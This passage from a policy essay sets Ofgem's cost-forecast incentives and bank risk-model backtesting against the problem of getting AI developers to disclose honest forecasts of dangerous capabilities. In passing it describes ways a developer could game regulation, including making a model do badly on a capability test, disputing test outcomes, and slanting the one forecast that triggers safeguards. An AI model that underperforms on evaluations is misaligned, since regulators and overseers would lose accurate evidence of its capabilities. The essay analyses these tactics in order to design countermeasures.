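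Ofgem gave its reasons for dropping the scheme in a December 2018 consultation, also called *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology*. The most important was that Ofgem based its own cost estimate partly on the companies' forecasts, so a company could exaggerate in the hope of raising the estimate against which Ofgem would judge it. Even a small effect on the estimate can make exaggerating worthwhile. Suppose the company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110, and this raises Ofgem's estimate from 100 to 101. By the scheme's formula, the company's total is then about 2.1, compared with 1.7 for an honest forecast. If the estimate rises to 105, the total is 4.6.

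The other reasons had more to do with how companies behave:

- A company that dreads overspending may prefer a high forecast even if it earns less on average.
- Ofgem saw no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts, so the people who wrote the forecasts may have had little to gain from accuracy.
- The scheme was complicated, which made it hard to explain inside a company.
- It did little to punish moderate exaggeration. Even a strengthened version would have charged a company only about 1% of its spending for a forecast 15% too high.

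The gas distribution version was even weaker. In an example from the 2018 slides, a company that spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million because it had forecast £105 million.

Ofgem also changed the payments after the electricity companies had submitted their plans. Originally, a company had to match Ofgem's estimate to break even. Ofgem then cut its estimates, which would have left none of these companies with an upfront reward, so it moved the break-even point to 2.9% above the estimate. This cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas, whose customers help pay for the networks, appealed, arguing that companies would take future penalties less seriously if they expected Ofgem to soften them. Ofgem replied that companies would stop revealing good information if it changed the benchmark afterwards and wiped out their rewards. The CMA partly upheld this part of the appeal and cut the companies'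 revenue by around £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, by the economics consultancy Oxera.

Rewarding a good plan up front was expensive too. Ofgem accepted one electricity group's plan early and paid the group £173 million for submitting it. Ofgem had put the total benefit to the group at around £250 million, but its consultants later estimated about £510 million. Ofgem still thought the early deal had probably been worthwhile, because it put pressure on the other companies to cut their own forecasts. That pressure depends on having several similar companies to compare, and those are harder to find among a handful of frontier AI developers.

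### What Ofgem tried next

After this consultation, Ofgem announced the replacement for gas networks and electricity transmission in its decision, *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (May 2019). The replacement gave companies a 50% share of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate independently, and 15% on the rest. If half of a company's costs were of each kind, its overall share would be 32.5%. Companies could raise their share by supplying independent evidence, such as the results of competitive tenders.

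A separate incentive covered the quality of the plan. A company lost 0.5% of its allowance for leaving out required information and 10% of the value of any badly justified costs that Ofgem removed. It could also earn a reward for forecasting costs below a benchmark, if Ofgem could use the information. Ofgem capped the overall reward or penalty at 2% of the allowance.

This approach relies much less on a formula that makes telling the truth a company's best strategy. Ofgem concentrates on what it can check and limits how much a company can gain from the rest.

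The problem hasn't gone away. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), for the next round of budgets, has a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". Six of eight companies earned rewards for their plans in that round, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies requested, compared with 84% in the previous round. A regulator and a company can disagree about efficient costs in good faith, but there is little sign here that companies have started asking for less.

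### How bank supervisors check risk models

Banks have to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses, and riskier banks have to hold more. Supervisors let many large banks measure the risk of their trading with their own models. A common measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank with a value-at-risk of $100 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

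The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a check on these models in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). In backtesting, a supervisor counts the breaches, meaning the days on which the bank lost more than its value-at-risk. The number of breaches determines a multiplier, which the supervisor applies to the bank's own measure of risk to get its capital requirement. The Basel Committee now uses these zones:

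| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each breach |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The zones allow for luck. By the Basel Committee's figures, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches. A bank whose true breach rate is 2%, twice what it claims, still has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The Committee therefore treats amber as a reason to ask questions, and only red as near-certain evidence of a problem.

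A higher multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. If a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million, an honest report in the green zone leads to a requirement of $150 million. If the bank reports $50 million and ends up in the red zone, the requirement is 50 × 2.00 = $100 million, which is still a third lower. The timing also favours the bank. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) explains that a bank weighs lower capital requirements now against penalties later if the supervisor catches it under-reporting. The main deterrent is that the supervisor can stop the bank from using its model.

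### Evidence that banks understate their risks

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' value-at-risk reports with their later trading losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk substantially more often in the following quarter. In the paper's 2014 draft, a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many of these breaches. One would expect this pattern if banks understated their risk to save capital, because a bank that is short of capital gains most from a lower capital requirement.

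Another possible explanation is that a market shock could reduce a bank's equity and also make its old data a poor guide to future losses, without anyone being dishonest. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting jumps. The results supported the view that banks underreported partly to save capital.

They also found more underreporting at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was at risk. Banks' reports were therefore least informative when accuracy mattered most, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015).

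The same thing seems to happen with ordinary lending. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany, where regulators had begun to let banks use their own models to set capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the default rates banks predicted to regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low.

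A 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans banks made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates, even though the banks assigned them lower risk for regulatory purposes. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in, but reported a lower risk to the regulator. An AI developer would be doing the same if it planned around a forecast of 30% but disclosed 10%.

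Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than increasingly complex models. Sizova keeps banks' own reports but has the regulator set capital requirements and penalties together, so that banks do better by reporting honestly. Her approach fits the $50 million example, where a regulator that doubled the cost of its safeguards would also have to double the fine.

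### Applying this to AI forecasts

A bank's model produces 250 results in a year of trading, while an AI developer might make four capability forecasts. With so few forecasts, luck would determine most of the penalty. In principle, a proper scoring rule still gives the right incentive, even for a single forecast, because honesty minimizes the expected penalty. But at $1.25 billion per point, an honest forecast of 30% costs $500 million more if the model crosses the threshold than if it doesn't, while honesty saves only $50 million on average. If the model crosses, the company owes $612.5 million despite having told the truth, and a court might reasonably question that penalty.

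The regulator could spread the risk over many smaller questions, such as the loss a training run will reach or a model's score on a particular benchmark. These resolve quickly and give useful evidence about the developer's methods. But a developer could answer fifty harmless questions honestly and slant its answer only to the one that triggers safeguards.

Large fines also give companies a reason to dispute or manipulate the outcome. After disclosing a 10% chance that its model would cross the threshold, a developer would owe $12.5 million if the model didn't cross it and just over $1 billion if it did. To avoid the larger fine, the developer could argue that the attack needed a little human help, or make sure the model did badly on the test.

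Banks have had this trouble even with something as measurable as trading profit. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) showed that most banks tested their risk models against profits that included fees and commissions, which the models weren't meant to predict. Fee income can offset trading losses, so a poor model could pass. Supervisors and banks can get the definition of a daily loss wrong, and "can break into well-defended systems" will be harder to define. That is one more reason to have an outside tester decide whether a forecast was right.

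The Brier score does avoid Ofgem's biggest problem, because it compares the forecast with the outcome and doesn't need the regulator's own estimate.

### Forecasts that change what happens

An AI developer can do a lot to make its forecast come true, whereas a bank can't easily move markets to match its value-at-risk estimate. For example, a developer that disclosed a 10% chance of reaching a capability that year could postpone a training run from October to January. The delay may be welcome, since it gives the regulator more time.

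The incentive is much worse for high forecasts. Suppose a developer honestly discloses a 90% chance of producing the dangerous model by 31 December and then runs into delays. At $1.25 billion per point, it would owe $12.5 million if it met that date and just over $1 billion if it didn't, so it could save about $1 billion by hurrying. For this reason alone, a regulator should not attach large fines to forecasts of dangerous capabilities without protecting developers that slow down.

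One protection is to make the forecast conditional. The developer could estimate the chance that the model crosses the threshold if the training run goes ahead on a stated date and at a stated size, and the regulator would cancel the score if the plan changed. But a developer could escape a bad score by changing its plan slightly, so an auditor would have to decide whether the developer had a good reason for the change.

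The regulator's response can also alter the outcome. Requiring better security doesn't stop a model from becoming a capable hacker, but stopping the training run does. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 60% chance of crossing if left alone. The regulator stops any run with a forecast above 50%, which reduces the chance to 5%. The developer's choices look like this:

| Report | Regulator's response | Chance of crossing | Expected score |
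| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Stops the run | 5% | 0.35 |
| 49% | Lets the run continue | 60% | 0.25 |
| 5% | Lets the run continue | 60% | 0.54 |

The developer gets a better score by reporting 49% than by telling the truth, even if it loses nothing by stopping the run. The regulator could instead ask for the chance of crossing the threshold if the run continues, and score the forecast only if it does continue. But the regulator would then never score forecasts that caused a stop, so a developer that exaggerated to impress investors would escape a penalty, though it would have to give up a training run.

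### Very small chances of very large harm

Scoring rules work least well on the most important questions, such as how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. If a company believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.1%, the understatement worsens its expected Brier score by less than 0.0001. If understating the risk saved the company $50 million, the fine would have to be about $617 billion per point of Brier score to outweigh the saving.

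Other proper scoring rules penalize errors in small probabilities more heavily. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A fine of about $3.6 billion per unit of score would be enough, but a company that reported 0.1% would owe about $25 billion if the event occurred. A fine doesn't deter a company that will never pay it. Few companies could pay $25 billion, and after a real catastrophe the company or the court might no longer exist.

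The bank studies suggest that this problem also arises in less extreme cases. Banks underreported more when they were short of capital, which is also when they had the least to lose from a later penalty. An AI developer that is running out of money, or losing a race it thinks will decide its future, would be in a similar position. A regulator can't rely on later penalties to keep such a company honest, so it has to check the forecast beforehand or require some safeguards whatever the company discloses.

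### Penalising dishonesty instead of error

A scoring rule penalizes a company for being wrong. A regulator could instead use a wrong forecast as a reason to look more closely, and fine the company only if it finds that the forecast was insincere. Supervisors use the amber zone in roughly this way.

It also needs much smaller fines. Suppose the regulator inspects a developer's planning documents whenever a model crosses after a forecast below the trigger, and inspects one in ten of the other cases at random. If an inspection has an 80% chance of finding the memo with the 30% estimate, the chance of catching the developer is

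0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 = about 30%

A fine of $170 million is then enough to outweigh the $50 million saving, and an honest developer pays nothing. The weak point is the 80% chance, because if managers avoid writing down their real estimate and the chance falls to 20%, the fine has to be about $680 million. The regulator could help keep that chance high by requiring developers to keep dated copies of the forecasts they use for planning and to publish monthly fingerprints of those copies.

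An inspection is still unpleasant for a company that was merely unlucky, but regulators could inspect developers with good forecasting records less often. A regulator that pools several forecasts could also give more weight to developers whose past forecasts were accurate. Neither reward is worth much money, which is partly an advantage because developers would have little reason to rig a test to earn it.

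The regulator could also borrow from Ofgem's newer rules. It could charge a modest fixed penalty when a developer leaves out its method, its assumptions or the spread of opinion among its staff. It could rely more on the parts of a forecast that outsiders can check, such as a predicted loss based on logged training runs, and less on the final judgement about real attacks. A developer that wanted the regulator to trust its low forecast would then have a reason to get independent evidence for that judgement.

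Developers could pay their forecasters bonuses based on a proper scoring rule, another inexpensive measure that Ofgem's complaint about staff pay suggests. A researcher with $10,000 at stake has much less reason to distort a forecast than a company with $50 million at stake, although researchers who own shares in the company may care about the company's stake as well as their own.

All of this works better if developers know that they won't be punished for honest mistakes. Otherwise the safest course is to forecast as little as possible. The regulator could promise not to fine a company for a forecast that turns out wrong, however wrong it is, if the company meets a few conditions:

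- It disclosed the same number that its managers used for planning.
- It explained how it reached the number, including any serious disagreement among its staff.
- It kept its records and opened them to inspectors after a miss.
- It updated the forecast promptly when its own estimate changed.

These conditions are stricter than a general exemption for good faith, which a company could claim after disclosing a number that only its most optimistic executive believed. They don't penalize poor forecasting, but the regulator can respond to it by giving the company's forecasts less weight. Companies would probably find the duty to update hardest to keep. Suppose a developer honestly discloses an estimate of 10%, and its internal estimate later rises to 30%. The original statement wasn't false, but the developer should lose its protection if it doesn't disclose the change.
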